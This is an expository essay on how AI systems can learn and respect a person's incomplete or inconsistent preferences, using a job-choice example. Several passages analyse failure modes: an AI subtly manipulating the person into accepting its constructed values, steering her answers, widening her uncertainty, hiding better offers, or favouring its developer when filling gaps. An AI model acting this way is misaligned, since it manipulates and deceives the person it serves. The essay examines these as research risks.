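Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the human report that she can't compare two options, and giving the robot a separate payoff for each of her utilities. The robot then counts one action as better than another only if the first dominates the second, which in one version of the test means being better on every utility. They also assume that the human keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better. With these changes, no other action dominates deferring to a rational person, whether or not the robot is certain of her utilities.

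They also show that an AI can learn from such answers. In one example, a simulated person has two hidden utilities and may select both options when each is better on one of them. From 100 choices among 60 options, their method recovers both utilities, apart from changes of scale that don't affect her choices.

This result is weaker than the one for the original game, where deferring to a rational person was always the best action when the robot was uncertain. In the new game, deferring is only undominated, and other actions may be undominated too. If Mara has Q and the robot proposes P+, acting at once gives her (7,2). Deferring gives her (3,5), because she doesn't consider P+ better than Q and so keeps the job she has. Neither outcome dominates the other, so the theorem permits the robot to defer without requiring it to. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot takes no action in such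 cases, but that is a further rule for incomparable options.

The results also depend on several assumptions. The robot aims only to satisfy the human's preferences, maximizes expected utility, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Both players know the prior distribution and the amount of noise. The human sends honest messages, which the paper shows is in her interest in the basic game. Sending messages doesn't reduce the payoff. If deferring does reduce it, a robot that is certain of her utilities never defers, even if she makes no errors. Finally, the robot and the human need compatible beliefs about the world. Garber and colleagues show that the guarantees can fail when these beliefs differ, as Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge.

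### Why behaviour doesn't separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that we can't recover such an agent's preferences from behaviour alone, even if we favour simple explanations. This is a problem for anyone who blames the Bradley–Terry model and hopes to recover Mara's true preferences from her behaviour with a better model of human error.

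Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer has to infer both. Even if the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, it can't rule out any reward function. For any reward function, some planner would turn it into her actual behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

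Suppose Mara always picks P+ over P. At least four explanations predict these same choices. She may want more pay and choose well, or she may want less pay and reliably choose the opposite of what she wants. She may also want nothing and still act this way, or she may value doing whatever she does.

An AI that tries to act for her without assumptions about her planner risks a large regret, which is the value lost by not following the best policy for a given reward function. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

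Preferring the simplest explanation would favour the absurd ones over a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that explains her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, which sets a rough lower limit on the program's length. The absurd explanations come close to this limit. A program for the person who values whatever she does needs little beyond a description of her behaviour, while a realistic account must also describe her values and biases, which makes it longer.

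The explanation that she wants the opposite is about as simple as the realistic one. We can construct it by reversing the sign of her reward function and reversing it again inside the planner. The two changes cancel out and add very little to the program, so preferring simpler explanations gives us hardly any reason to choose an AI that helps her over one that works against her.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could technically get around the problem by designing a language in which the realistic explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would not be a reasonable language, but they accept that nobody has settled what counts as one, which is why parts of their argument are semi-formal.

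Two accounts of Mara's preferences may predict the same behavior and still imply opposite instructions for an AI acting on her behalf, so it matters a great deal which one we accept. In science, the choice between equivalent theories often doesn't matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that if two theories will always make the same predictions, we can use either of them to predict.

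Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's values or planning that it cannot learn from observation. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. For Mara, one such assumption would be that her even split between P and Q reflects a gap in her preferences. Her choices would fit equally well with indifference, or with a strong preference for Q that she fails to act on whenever a choice gets difficult.

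### The reply from limited thinking

One reply is that we know something about how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe attempts to build known biases into models of choice, but the list of biases may be incomplete. They also describe attempts to learn a person's biases together with her preferences, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to these unless something constrains the possible errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest resource rationality as a constraint, which is the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention.

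This helps rule out the most absurd explanations. To reliably pick the worst option, a person has to work out which one it is, which takes about as much thought as finding the best. Limited resources would not lead her to spend that effort on defeating her own aims, but they could well lead her to use rules of thumb, stop searching at the first acceptable job, or overlook something that takes a long time to work out.

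Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this approach will work. In principle, researchers could explain many biases as the best use of limited thinking in the environment in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. The second objection applies to explanations based on evolution. A more modest version could assume only that people pursue their own goals with limited resources. That would still be a normative assumption, so this version accepts their theorem and works within it.

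The approach is more useful for finding errors than for filling gaps. If Mara tossed a coin because comparing P and Q would take all weekend, a resource-rational model would describe her well, and an AI could do the comparison for her. But she already knows the pay and the freedom of each job, and more thinking doesn't help her decide how to weigh them. Modeling her coin toss as an unfinished calculation means assuming that the calculation has an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat such cases separately and suggest representing them with partial orders or several utilities.

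### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the impossibility result, proposed a more elaborate repair. His method is to identify a person's preferences from the way she thinks rather than from her behaviour, and then combine them into a utility function.

The construction starts from partial preferences. In a partial preference, a person uses her own mental model of the world to compare situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each comparison is weighted by how strongly she feels about it. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as her preferences is a normative assumption. This assumption avoids the impossibility result because two people who behave identically may have different mental models.

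The procedure would work roughly as follows.

1. Find out the person's partial preferences, including those she would form if someone asked her a short hypothetical question. The questions must be short because a long conversation could create the preferences it was supposed to discover.
2. Group similar preferences together and extend each group so that it ranks all possible situations on that one criterion. Preferences about very unfamiliar situations get less weight.
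3. Put the different criteria on a common scale and add them up according to their weights.
4. Adjust the weights using her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. A weak meta-preference need not override a strong ordinary preference.

Some meta-preferences concern the procedure itself. For example, a philosopher might want it to give more weight to higher-order preferences. The resulting utility function is supposed to represent the person at a particular time, with factual mistakes removed, and not an idealized version of her. If she is selfish, it will be selfish too.

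Armstrong knew that human preferences are very far from a utility function. He wanted one anyway because he thought utility functions were much more likely to remain stable when an agent can modify itself. He expected human preferences to become fixed before long, and thought it safer to choose a stable version than to let an unstable one drift until it settled. Utility functions are also easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another.

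For Mara, the procedure would begin with two partial preferences, one for more pay and one for more freedom. If she also wanted to care less about money, that could narrow her range of weights. Unless it narrowed the range enough, the procedure would still have to pick a weight from within it, and that choice would determine whether P+ or Q ranked higher. Armstrong says that the person's own rate of exchange between her preferences should determine how to combine them, but Mara has a range of acceptable rates.

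The common scale involves a similar choice. With equal weights, P+ scores 4.5 and Q scores 4. If we stretch the freedom scale by half, P+ scores 5 and Q scores 5.25, so Q now ranks higher even though Mara and the jobs are the same.

Armstrong accepted that the procedure would construct a utility function rather than discover one, and that designers would make some arbitrary choices. He hoped these choices wouldn't matter much, because any reasonable synthesis would include the person's strong objections to disasters. That is plausible if the aim is to prevent an AI from cutting people off from all human contact to spare them pain. It doesn't help Mara much, because neither job is a disaster and the arbitrary choices decide which one she gets.

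Another objection was that someone who values positive conscious experience may have no idea which physical systems are conscious, so extending that preference to every possible situation requires solving a philosophical problem. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this. Critics also questioned whether a utility function suited the purpose, and pointed out that once a designer has chosen a procedure and a model of the person, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its result against.

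Armstrong noted that people tend to reject values that others impose on them. If an AI tells Mara what she really prefers, she may well say that it's wrong. He suggested involving the person in constructing her values. He also said we might want the AI to subtly manipulate her towards accepting the result, if we were confident it was safe. That would remove her objection by changing the person who was supposed to judge the result.

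### Imposing axioms while asking

Another option is to require coherence from the start. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) distinguish empirical alignment, which takes its target from observed human behaviour, from prescriptive alignment, which takes it from axioms set in advance. They favour prescriptive alignment where possible because they think people are fairly good at stating rational axioms but rather bad at following them.

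Rodemann and colleagues' case is partly statistical, because some errors in observed preferences do not shrink as the data set grows. For example, people tend to agree with whatever the question suggests, or to favour the first or last item on a list. They also cite a study by Kirk and colleagues in which the preferences people showed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey.

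An AI could apply this idea to Mara by imposing Transitivity as it questions her. Once she has said she prefers P+ to P and has picked P over Q, it would record P+ over Q without asking, so her record could never become circular. This is a reasonable way to catch slips, especially if the AI shows her the conflict and lets her decide which answer to withdraw.

But if she still has to answer every question, the order of the questions affects the result. Suppose the AI asks about P and Q first. Half the time she picks P, and it follows that P+ ranks above Q. The other half she picks Q, so the AI has to ask about P+ and Q, and she decides by another coin toss. P+ therefore ends up above Q three times in four. If the AI asks about P+ and Q first, P+ ends up above Q only half the time.

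The problem comes from requiring Mara to rank every pair. If she can decline to rank a pair, the AI records only her preference for P+ over P, and Transitivity adds nothing to it. She might well accept Transitivity as a standard for her own judgments, since following it avoids contradictions, but Completeness would require judgments she lacks. Rodemann and colleagues' argument therefore supports imposing an axiom only if the person would accept it, and Mara has no evident reason to accept Completeness.

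### How repair does on the five tests

Repair is fully decisive because once Mara has a utility function, the AI can use it to compare any two jobs or lotteries between jobs.

In exchange, the repair is less faithful to her actual preferences. In her case it keeps the clear preference for P+ over P, but adds a preference for P+ over Q that she doesn't have. If her preferences ran in a circle, it would have to overrule at least one of them. The added preference can matter even though she has no objection to P+, because people often care about settling such questions themselves, and an AI that is sure of its repaired version has no reason to ask her.

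The AI's choices are consistent over time as long as it keeps the same utility function, so it would never move Mara from P+ to Q and then to P. An AI that keeps refitting the function as it collects answers is less reliable. With only ten answers per pair, coin tosses alone would put Q above P+ about 6% of the time, even if she picked P+ over P every time.

Refitting also gives the AI an incentive to change the person. If the AI is scored by whatever function fits her latest answers, it can score higher by steering her towards answers that are easy to satisfy. Fixing the function at the start removes that incentive, but the AI will then keep serving her old preferences after she has changed her mind for good reasons.

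Mara can confirm that the AI ranks P+ above P, but she has nothing to check its ranking of P+ and Q against. The AI could help by telling her which rankings came from her, which it added, and what weight on pay it assumed. If she then approved a weight of 0.5, the choice of P+ would be based on her decision. If she declined to pick a weight, it would be clear that the AI had no authority from her to use one.

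## Requiring only that the AI never choose a dominated option

Repairing Mara's preferences means adding ones she doesn't have. We could instead leave her preferences as they are and require only that the AI respect every ranking she has. It would be free to choose between options she hasn't ranked against each other.

### Preserving the person's order

One way to make this precise is an order-preserving definition, under which the AI is aligned if it ranks *y* at least as high as *x* whenever the person does. The definition applies to people whose rankings have gaps because it relies on rankings rather than utilities. It also avoids comparing the AI's utilities with the person's, which would make no sense because each scale has its own zero point and unit.

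In this form the definition has two flaws. An AI that finds all options equally good satisfies it automatically, so it could give Mara P when P+ is available. The definition also, oddly, restricts the AI when a person is indifferent between two options but not when she has a gap between them. If she finds them exactly equally good, each is at least as good as the other, so the AI must find them equally good too and can't prefer the one that is quicker to arrange. If she has a gap between them, neither is at least as good as the other, so the AI may rank them in any way.

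We can exclude the indifferent AI by also requiring the AI to share the person's strict preferences. Mara prefers P+ to P, so the AI must too. The odd treatment of ties does little harm, because an AI that finds two options equally good can still pick either. A designer who wants the AI to break exact ties can keep only the condition on strict preferences.

An AI's choices are easier to observe than its rankings, so we can also state the requirement in terms of choices. An option is dominated if the person prefers some available alternative to it. Non-dominance requires that the AI never choose a dominated option. When Mara can have P, P+ or Q, the AI may choose P+ or Q but not P.

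The preferences must be Mara's own, not the AI's model of them. Otherwise an AI that had learned nothing about her would have no preferences to respect, so it would count as aligned whatever it did.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a similar minimum standard. He calls an AI benign if the preferences it effectively pursues are compatible with some combination of its stakeholders' preferences, so that its use of resources is Pareto efficient for them in the long run. This means no alternative would be better for one stakeholder without being worse for another. We can apply this standard to Mara by treating each weight she accepts as a stakeholder. P is then inefficient, because P+ is better at every weight.

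In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that AI systems shouldn't use complete rankings for high-stakes decisions about people's lives. The argument starts from theorems in population ethics, each showing that several plausible principles together rank possible worlds in a circle. One theorem shows that no complete ranking satisfies all four of these principles: some very happy population is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living; a large enough equal population can be at least as good as an unequal one of the same size; a population is better if everyone in it is happier; and adding worthwhile lives while making everyone else better off is no worse.

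These theorems concern large populations, but Eckersley expects similar conflicts between almost any competing objectives, including wellbeing, freedom and knowledge. Learning the objectives from people doesn't help, because their choices between pairs of options will reflect the same conflicting principles.

Eckersley's preferred response is to let the AI leave some comparisons open. Eckersley proves that the AI must leave at least two open to break a circle of any length. For example, the car buyer prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If the AI drops only her preference for A over C, it still ranks C above B and B above A, so by Transitivity it must rank C above A, and that comparison is not open.

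An AI could instead assign probabilities to the comparisons. Eckersley shows that in a circle of *n* comparisons, at least one of them must then have at least a 1/*n* probability of violating the principle behind it. For three comparisons, this is the same arithmetic as the sum-to-2 test, because three probabilities that add up to at most 2 can't all be above two-thirds.

### A set of utility functions

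Mara prefers one job to another only when every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 favours it, so a set of utility functions, one per weight, represents her preferences. To check whether she prefers one job to another, the AI only needs to compare their values at 0.3 and 0.7. Each job's value changes at a constant rate as the weight changes, so a job that scores higher at both ends of the range also scores higher everywhere in between.

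| Post | (pay, freedom) | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (6,2) | 3.20 | 4.80 |
| P+ | (7,2) | 3.50 | 5.50 |
| Q | (3,5) | 4.40 | 3.60 |
| R | (4.5,3.4) | 3.73 | 4.17 |

P+ has a higher number than P in both columns, so Mara prefers it. In every other pair, including those with the new post R, each job has the higher number in one column, so she has a gap.

This approach also works for preferences unrelated to pay and freedom. The economist Robert Aumann studied utility theory without Completeness in 1962. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes Aumann's example of someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if the lottery is very likely to give coffee, but prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. Over some range of probabilities in between, the person may be unable to rank the cocoa and the lottery, so there may be no exact probability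 at which the preference switches.

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the general result that a set of utility functions can represent a person's preferences over lotteries if those preferences satisfy Transitivity, Independence and a suitable form of Continuity. The person finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. If the preferences also satisfy Completeness, one function is enough, which is the standard case. Most of the theory therefore still holds without Completeness.

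Preference gaps require a set of utility functions only when they follow a pattern that *Why Not Subagents?* calls strong incompleteness. Its example is someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. Mara has the same pattern with P+, P and Q. Without this pattern, a single utility function can treat the gaps as ties. Similarly, Gustafsson treats a gap as indifference if any small loss would settle it.

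The AI could lose some of Mara's preferences, depending on how it stores them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list vector-valued and interval-valued utilities among the ways to represent incomplete preferences. Each row of the table is a vector of two utilities. An AI could instead store only the range of each job's value, which runs from 3.2 to 4.8 for P and from 3.5 to 5.5 for P+. If it ranked two jobs only when their ranges didn't overlap, it would miss Mara's preference for P+ over P, even though P+ is better at every weight.

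### Undominated options that are never best

The post R is a compromise between P+ and Q. It is better than P+ at weights below about 0.36 and better than Q at weights above about 0.52, so neither of them dominates it. But R is never the best job, because Q is best at weights below 3/7 and P+ is best above that. At 3/7, P+ and Q tie at 4.14, while R scores 3.87.

Non-dominance permits the AI to choose R. A stricter definition could rule R out by requiring the AI to choose a job that is best at some weight Mara accepts. A cautious person might object to ruling it out, because R's lowest value, 3.73, is higher than those of P+ (3.5) and Q (3.6).

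However, a coin toss between P+ and Q has an expected value of 1.5*w* + 3.5, which is higher than R's value of 1.1*w* + 3.4 at every weight. Its lowest value is 3.95. If Mara evaluates lotteries by their expected value at each weight, she prefers the coin toss to R. More generally, when the acceptable weights form a continuous range and there are finitely many options, an option that is never best is worse at every acceptable weight than some lottery over the others.

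So the two definitions disagree about R only if the AI can't randomize or if Mara doesn't evaluate lotteries this way. She might not, because once the coin lands she will have either P+ or Q, and she doesn't prefer either one to R. If she would rather have R for certain, we should take that preference seriously, but then a set of weights doesn't fully describe what she wants.

Christiano's standard contains both ideas. R is Pareto efficient when the AI chooses a single job, but isn't best under any combination of Mara's weights. The difference disappears if the AI makes many similar choices, because it can favour pay in some and freedom in others. This has the same effect as the coin toss, which may be why the standard refers to the long run.

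### A series of permitted swaps

Non-dominance fails the test of consistency over a series of choices. It permits the AI to move Mara from P+ to Q and later from Q to P, because she doesn't rank Q against either P+ or P. She then ends up in her old job with lower pay. If the AI tosses a coin at each step, the chance of this is one in four.

Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and traces it to the philosopher Ruth Chang. It is a non-forcing pump, meaning the person's preferences never require her to go along with it. A swindler couldn't rely on it, since Mara might stop at Q, but it can happen without a swindler if she gets ordinary job offers and her AI breaks ties carelessly.

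The AI can avoid the loss if it remembers what it has turned down. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) proposes that an agent never choose anything it considers worse than an option it previously turned down. After moving Mara out of P+, the AI could still keep her in Q or move her to R, but it couldn't move her to P.

Thornley proves that this history rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers it will get, and it takes its later choices into account when making earlier ones. To see why, suppose the rule made the AI pass over P and take some job S that Mara likes even less. She prefers P+ to P and P to S, so she prefers P+ to S. Both later options are worse than P+, so an AI that had looked ahead would never have given up P+ to reach them.

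Real assistants don't know every future offer. If Mara's employer at Q closes without warning and only P and S remain, the rule forbids both. The rule fails her only when it forbids every remaining option. If it permits at least one, she can't prefer a forbidden option to it. The forbidden option is worse than something the AI turned down, so by Transitivity the permitted option would be worse than that too, and the rule would forbid it. When the rule forbids everything, the AI should ignore the lost offers, which in Mara's case means taking P. Thornley would attribute the loss to missing information rather than a defect in her preferences.

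Petersen's version of the rule, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, applies to whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the available plans that are still acceptable and follows one that it hasn't already abandoned. Petersen distinguishes an agent whose preferences can't force it into a sure loss from an opportunistic agent, which never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The rule is meant to produce an opportunistic agent.

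To see why sure gains matter, suppose Mara starts in P and can reach P+ only by first moving to Q. An AI that moves her only to jobs she prefers to her current one will turn down Q and leave her in P. It avoids the earlier money pump but misses a raise she would certainly want. If it compares whole plans instead, it will find that staying in P is worse than moving to Q and then to P+.

Comparing plans also matters when the results of several choices add up. Suppose Mara takes two one-year contracts and cares about her total pay and total freedom. This year she can have P or Q, and next year P+ or Q. If the AI picks P and then Q, her total is (9,7). Picking Q and then P+ gives her (10,7), which is more pay and the same freedom. Neither job in the worse plan is dominated in its own year. A history rule that compares single jobs doesn't prevent this mistake, because the AI never takes a job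 worse than one it had already turned down.

Petersen's rule builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for choosing with incomplete preferences that Bradley (2015) proposes in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley shows that Strong Maximality always permits at least one option exactly when the person's preferences contain no circle that includes a strict preference. The car buyer has such a circle, so non-dominance would forbid all three cars.

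### An argument against the history rule

Gustafsson argues that a rational person can't defend gaps in her preferences by appealing to what she has turned down. He assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. He also assumes that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be, unless the person's preferences or beliefs were irrational to begin with.

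If Mara goes from P+ to Q to P, Gustafsson argues that her mistake was leaving P+. When she chooses between Q and P, she can no longer have P+. Gustafsson treats having turned it down as a sunk cost, so only the remaining jobs should matter to her. But whether it was rational to leave P+ can't depend on what she does later. Leaving P+ for Q in those circumstances must therefore have been irrational even if she then stays in Q, although she doesn't prefer P+ to Q. Gustafsson uses this as part of a case that rationality requires Completeness.

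The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz rejects the assumption that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. In Mara's case, a weight of 0.3 supports moving from P+ to Q, and a weight of 0.7 supports moving from Q to P. Each move is reasonable under some weight she accepts, but P is worse than P+ under every weight. Gustafsson replies that calling the series irrational doesn't help if this never gives her a reason to stop.

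That reply is weaker against someone designing an AI, who can give it a record of past offers and instruct it to consult the record. Mara has good reason to want this, since she has to live with the job she ends up in. Gustafsson's argument does show that the history rule adds something to her preferences, because her attitude to Q and P alone doesn't require the AI to refuse P. But the argument concerns what a rational person would prefer, and an AI that serves Mara has to deal with the gaps in her preferences whether or not she ought to have them.

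The rule's main drawback is that it makes the right choice depend on the past. Imagine two people with exactly Mara's preferences who both have job Q and an offer of P. If one of them previously left P+, the AI may not move her to P, but it may move the other. Checking whether the AI has followed the rule therefore requires a log of earlier offers. The designer must also decide how long an old offer counts and whether it still counts if circumstances change.

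As the log grows, the AI has fewer ways to fill each gap, and it may start to act as if Mara had a complete ranking. Researchers call this trammelling. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that Petersen's proposal just moves trammelling to the start, when the agent rules out plans, and doesn't prevent it. In the original example, though, the restriction does Mara little harm. An AI that plans ahead rules out ending in P because P+ is available, which is what she wants, and can still choose between P+ and Q.

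### Take the sugar

So far we have mostly assumed that the AI knows what each choice will lead to. If it doesn't, we have to decide whether dominance applies to the gambles or to their outcomes in each possible situation. The philosopher Caspar Hare's "take the sugar" puzzle shows that the two approaches can give different answers.

In Mara's version, a coin toss determines which of two sealed envelopes contains a contract for P and which contains one for Q. Someone then adds a point of pay to the contract in the left envelope, turning P into P+ or Q into Q+, where Q+ scores (4,5). The AI must pick an envelope without knowing how the coin landed.

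| Coin | Left envelope | Right envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | P+ (7,2) | Q (3,5) |
| Tails | Q+ (4,5) | P (6,2) |

If the coin landed heads, Mara has no preference between P+ and Q. If it landed tails, she has no preference between Q+ and P, since Q+ is better only at weights below 0.6. Either way, she doesn't prefer the contents of the left envelope, so the AI may take either envelope under a state-by-state test.

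The left envelope is the better gamble at every weight. Both envelopes give an even chance of the two types of job, but the left one always adds a point of pay, so its expected value is 2*w* + 3.5, compared with *w* + 3.5 for the right. This ranking also follows from Independence. Replacing P with P+ in the right-hand gamble improves it, and then replacing Q with Q+ improves it again and produces the left-hand gamble.

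Francis and Gustafsson defend the second answer in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Their principle, Stochastic Dominance, requires a person to prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of outcomes she prefers. The opposing principle, Statewise Maximality, allows her to have no preference for the left envelope because it is certain that she does not prefer its contents to those of the right one. One argument for this is that she knows in advance that she would have no preference if she had full information. Another is that final outcomes take priority over gambles. Francis and Gustafsson reject both arguments.

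The test on gambles is better for an AI that makes many decisions under uncertainty. The state-by-state test would allow the AI to take the right-hand envelope every time. If it did so in a hundred such situations, Mara would get about the same mix of jobs but give up a point of pay each time.

If the AI applies the test on gambles only at the moment of choice, it can lose the extra pay without breaking the rule. Before opening the envelopes, it must take the left one. If it looks first, it finds two jobs that Mara doesn't rank and may take either, so it could look every time and take the right envelope every time. Comparing plans prevents this. The plan "look, then take the right envelope" gives the same chances as taking the right envelope unopened, so the left envelope dominates it. Looking can still be useful, because it lets the AI always choose the job with more freedom. That plan is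 undominated because it is better than taking the left envelope unopened at weights below 3/7.

### Who fills the gaps

Non-dominance rules out bad choices but often leaves several others, so we still have to say who or what picks among them. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, looking harder for a clearly better option, and doing research to settle the question. None of them is ideal, and the last two roughly amount to leaving the choice to the AI.

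Asking Mara respects her authority over her own life, and thinking about the question may lead her to form a preference. But the rule doesn't require the AI to ask. In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the assistance game, deferring to the person can likewise be permitted without being required. Deferring is also impractical in some cases. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed over every hard choice would defeat its own purpose and create serious safety hazards.

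Tossing a coin is quick and easy, and it favours neither option systematically, but it suits some choices better than others. Wang contrasts choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a student must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. Picking at random seems fine for the holiday but inappropriate for the student. It also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, because the result depends only partly on what the decision-maker thought. A choice of career is probably closer to the student's case, so Mara may reasonably object if the AI tosses a coin without asking her.

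The status quo is predictable and protects Mara from arbitrary choices by the AI. But whoever sets her starting point then determines the result, and the AI may have set it itself. As we saw, an AI that leaves her where she is unless it finds a job she prefers can also miss P+ when she can reach it only through Q.

If the AI decides, it can gain a lot of influence without breaking the rule. Suppose Mara has ten gaps about unrelated matters, each with two options, so that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations are permitted. An AI with a slight bias towards jobs, homes and services that benefit its developer could choose the most profitable combination, and every choice would pass. Two AIs could both satisfy non-dominance and still give her very different lives.

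The number is smaller when the gaps are related. In the example with two one-year contracts, one of the four combinations was worse than another, even though each contract was undominated in its year. An AI that compares whole plans will therefore have less freedom than one that considers each choice separately, but usually still a lot.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He also conjectures that agents certain of an open-ended objective would almost always try to. He proves neither claim. Even if both are true, they don't settle Mara's case, because an AI that respects her partial order may fill the gaps in it using an objective of its own, about which it is certain.

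Wang considers a more ambitious option, having the AI deliberate about a hard choice until it forms a preference. People can do this by reconsidering their priorities, and in doing so they partly decide who they want to be. Wang argues that current AI agents can't revise their objectives this way. Letting them do so would make them harder to interpret and could lead them away from human goals, and some trade-offs may be for people to make anyway. Wang doesn't recommend the approach, but it might be worthwhile if we want to hold an AI accountable for choices that it can't hand over and shouldn't leave to chance. If an AI resolved Mara's choice this way, it would form its own preference about her job, but she still wouldn't have one.

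### Whether an AI can recognize a gap

The AI must notice a gap before it can ask Mara about it or follow any other rule for filling it. Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that current AI agents can't notice gaps because they are built to optimize. As we saw earlier, an agent that uses fixed weights or Pareto optimization can't detect them.

Wang identifies three consequences for alignment. If no single set of weights is right, a system that needs a single set can't match the person's values. People may distrust an AI that never finds a decision hard, just as they would distrust a person who felt no difficulty in the student's position. Training on choices also becomes unreliable, because the data don't show whether someone had a preference, picked arbitrarily, or formed a preference by thinking it over.

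When a language model outputs text calling a choice hard, Wang doesn't count this as recognizing a gap, because the model is predicting text and isn't weighing the options as a decision-maker. Measures of the model's uncertainty don't reliably identify gaps either. Policy entropy, for instance, is high when an agent gives several actions similar probabilities, which can happen because of a gap, a tie or missing information.

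Wang suggests giving the AI several reward models with slightly different weights. If they all score the same option highest, the AI has a preference. If they all score the options equally, it is indifferent, and if they score different options highest, it has found a gap. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person's acceptable rankings to the members of a jury. Robust optimization also considers many weights at once, but it assumes that one of them is correct and unknown, whereas Wang's proposal assumes that there is no correct weight.

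With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, this method would correctly find Mara's preference for P+ over P and her gap between P+ and Q. But the range of weights has to come from the person. If the designer just varied the weight around 0.5, the AI would report gaps for a person whose weight is exactly 0.5 and who has none. The AI also has to use the models to compare the jobs in pairs. If it took only the top-ranked job from each model, it would overlook R, which non-dominance permits, because no model ever ranks R first.

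Wang hasn't tested the proposal, though Benavoli and colleagues' simulation suggests that AI systems can learn about gaps when people can report them. Wang accepts that learning from labelled data is possible in principle, but doubts that people can reliably tell a gap from a tie or from uncertainty. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants seem to have told gaps from ties, but they compared simple gambles, and telling the two apart may be harder with jobs or long texts.

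Eckersley notes a related problem with systems that already let people say they are unsure or indifferent. These systems usually treat the answer as a lack of information or as a sign that the options are about equally good, and then fit a complete ranking anyway. So besides collecting the right answers, the AI needs an objective that leaves gaps where the person has no ranking.

### Moving the limits of the rule

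The non-dominance rule doesn't score the AI on how well it satisfies Mara's preferences, so the AI gains nothing under the rule by making her easier to please. But an AI with its own aims can gain more permitted options by making her less sure of what she wants. Suppose a job that scores (11,2) becomes available. It is better than Q at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, so the AI may not choose Q. If the AI persuades her that a weight of 0.2 is also reasonable, Q scores 4.6 at that weight and the new job only 3.8. She then has a gap between the two, so the AI may give her Q.

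An AI can also get around the rule by controlling which options are available. P is dominated only if P+ is on the list, so an AI that never looks for better-paid versions of a job can give Mara P without choosing a dominated option. The definition therefore needs a standard for how hard the AI must search and for what counts as available.

Mara can easily spot a breach when the list of offers is fixed. If she sees that P+ was available and the AI gave her P, she can object without a theory of her own preferences. It is harder for her to detect offers that the AI never showed her, or a bias in how it chooses between jobs that she doesn't rank, because each choice looks acceptable on its own. She could ask the AI to record every offer it found and to state in advance how it will choose between unranked jobs.

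## Building a ranking from contradictory choices

Non-dominance works only if the person's ranking has no circles. It rules out all three of the car buyer's options, and it leaves open which ranking the AI should use for the job-seeker whose preference between P and Q depends on the conversation. An AI serving either of them could instead start from their choices and keep only the comparisons that those choices never contradict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed this idea for economists who evaluate policies for people with conflicting choices. In their view, choices deserve respect because they are the person's own, whether or not they reflect a utility function.

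### Menus, conditions and unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice by its menu and its ancillary condition. The menu is the set of options the person can have, given the information available to her. The ancillary condition is anything about the situation that may affect her choice but that we don't count as part of the options, such as when she chooses, the order of a list, or a number someone mentions beforehand.

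To separate features of an option from conditions of choice, they suggest asking what changes when someone else chooses on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if an AI picks it, so colour is a feature of the option. "Chosen by Mara at nine in the morning" stops being true once the AI chooses, so it is a condition of choice. This limits Broome's method of writing the context into the option. If we wrote in everything, each option would appear in only one situation, and the AI could learn nothing from Mara's past choices about a choice it makes for her. People can still disagree about where to draw the line. Mara may care about having picked her job herself, which this test counts as a condition of choice rather than a feature of the job.

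The unambiguous choice relation, written P\*, ranks *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the set of options she is willing to choose from menu *X* under condition *d*. Then

*x* P\* *y* if and only if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any *X* and *d* where *X* contains both *x* and *y*.

An option is an optimum on a menu if nothing else on the menu ranks above it. This is the same as being undominated, so an AI that follows non-dominance may choose any optimum.

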